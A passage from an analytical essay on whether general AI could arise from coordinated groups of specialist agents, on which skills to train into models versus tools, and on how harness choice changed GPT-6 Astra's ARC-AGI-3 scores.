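Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that, to count as patchwork AGI, a group would have to routinely solve tasks that no member could solve alone, in enough fields to be considered general. This test is stricter than Kilov's because the specialists must combine their abilities as well as cover many fields, so a router that only picks the best specialist for each question would fail it.

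The financial example shows why the test is hard to apply. The four agents differ mainly in their tools, so a single language model that could search, read documents and run code might produce the whole report. In that case, using four agents would have added no ability. A fair comparison would give the best single agent the same tools and amount of computing as the group. If the group still did better across many fields, cooperation would be the likely reason.

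The agents might also be copies of one base model, which Tomašev and colleagues see as an advantage because it reduces conflicts within the group. Such a group could be very capable, but it wouldn't support the idea that generality comes from joining narrow systems, because each member would already be a broadly trained model.

The coordinator, the agent that divides the work, raises the same problem Ngo saw in Drexler's services. Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI could appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. If the specialists stayed the same, much of the new capability would be due to the coordinator. They also consider groups without a coordinator, where agents find each other and buy the skills they lack. Such a group would be better evidence that generality is a property of the group, but so far it is hypothetical.

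The group may also include people whom the agents hire for narrow expert jobs or physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still call this patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and organised the work.

### Skills inside the model and skills in tools

Builders of such a system have to decide which skills to train into the main model and which to leave in separate programs. Hassabis described both choices in Y Combinator's April 2026 interview, *Demis Hassabis*. Google built Gemini from the beginning to handle more than text. He said this made the work harder at first, but he expected it to help in areas such as robotics. For household robots, however, he imagined small models that process sound and video locally and call a larger model only in certain circumstances.

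A sensible rule is to train a skill into the main model if it improves other skills, and to use a tool if it doesn't. The case for training in coding is fairly good, since the Olmo models also got better at mathematics after training on code, even if better working habits explain part of the gain. The case for training in chess is weaker, because nobody has shown that chess itself caused the ChessArena model's gains in other subjects. Stockfish therefore makes more sense as a tool for choosing moves.

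Methods from board games may be more useful to a general model than skill at the games. Hassabis said that the reasoning current models do before they answer brings back ideas from AlphaGo, and that Google DeepMind is revisiting Monte Carlo tree search on a larger scale and for more general use.

He still thought AI systems lacked some abilities, including learning continually, reasoning over long periods, some aspects of memory, and performing consistently. He put the chance that AGI needs one or two more big ideas at about 50%. AlphaGo found a brilliant new move in Go, but it couldn't have invented the game. One of his tests is whether a system could do that from a short description of what makes Go a good game, which is that the rules take five minutes to learn, mastery takes a lifetime or more, and a game fits into an afternoon.

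Hassabis thought that going beyond existing knowledge requires "some kind of analogical reasoning", and that current systems either lack it or people aren't using them in the right way. His view of what is missing is close to that of Krakauer and colleagues. The possibility that people are misusing the systems also matters, because how a model is set up can greatly change its results.

### One model, two scores

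In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games. The test comes from ARC Prize, the organisation that continues Chollet's benchmark. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of the games.

A language model can only play these games through a harness, a program that sends it the state of the game and passes its actions back. The harness also controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's system for managing the model's context. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, so the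 model can build on earlier work.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart, but they come from different effort settings. At high effort, the gap is 45 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points.

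The effect isn't unique to Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the new model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, not with the 99.9% that many people used. The improvement is still very large.

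The harness deserves only part of the credit for the gap. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and no specialist that can solve them. It lets the model keep what it has already worked out, whereas adding Stockfish to a language model brings in chess skill from outside. Astra must have been able to discover the rules, or better memory wouldn't have helped. But without that memory it failed to complete much of the test, so the 99.9% result depended on both the model and the harness.

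Which score matters depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do in practice has more reason to look at the other score, since people also rely on remembering what they have just learned.

Astra was efficient as well as successful. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The number of actions is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, but it reflects only experience within the game. His formula also counts prior knowledge, and Astra had a great deal of that from training.

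Astra's notes are relevant to the standard that Krakauer and colleagues set. In them, Astra described the games as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand to track objects and plans. A mere collection of calculators wouldn't produce such a compact description of a new problem. But the shorthand was in written notes about particular games, so it doesn't show that the network has compact internal ideas that it reuses across different fields.

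In a third harness, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Astra still differs from QUEEN because it made its own specialists when it needed them and used them together, while QUEEN's developers designed the connection between its chess network and its language model.

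ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". By its definition, an AGI could learn anything people can, with no more effort than they need. ARC-AGI-3 covers only a small part of that, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.
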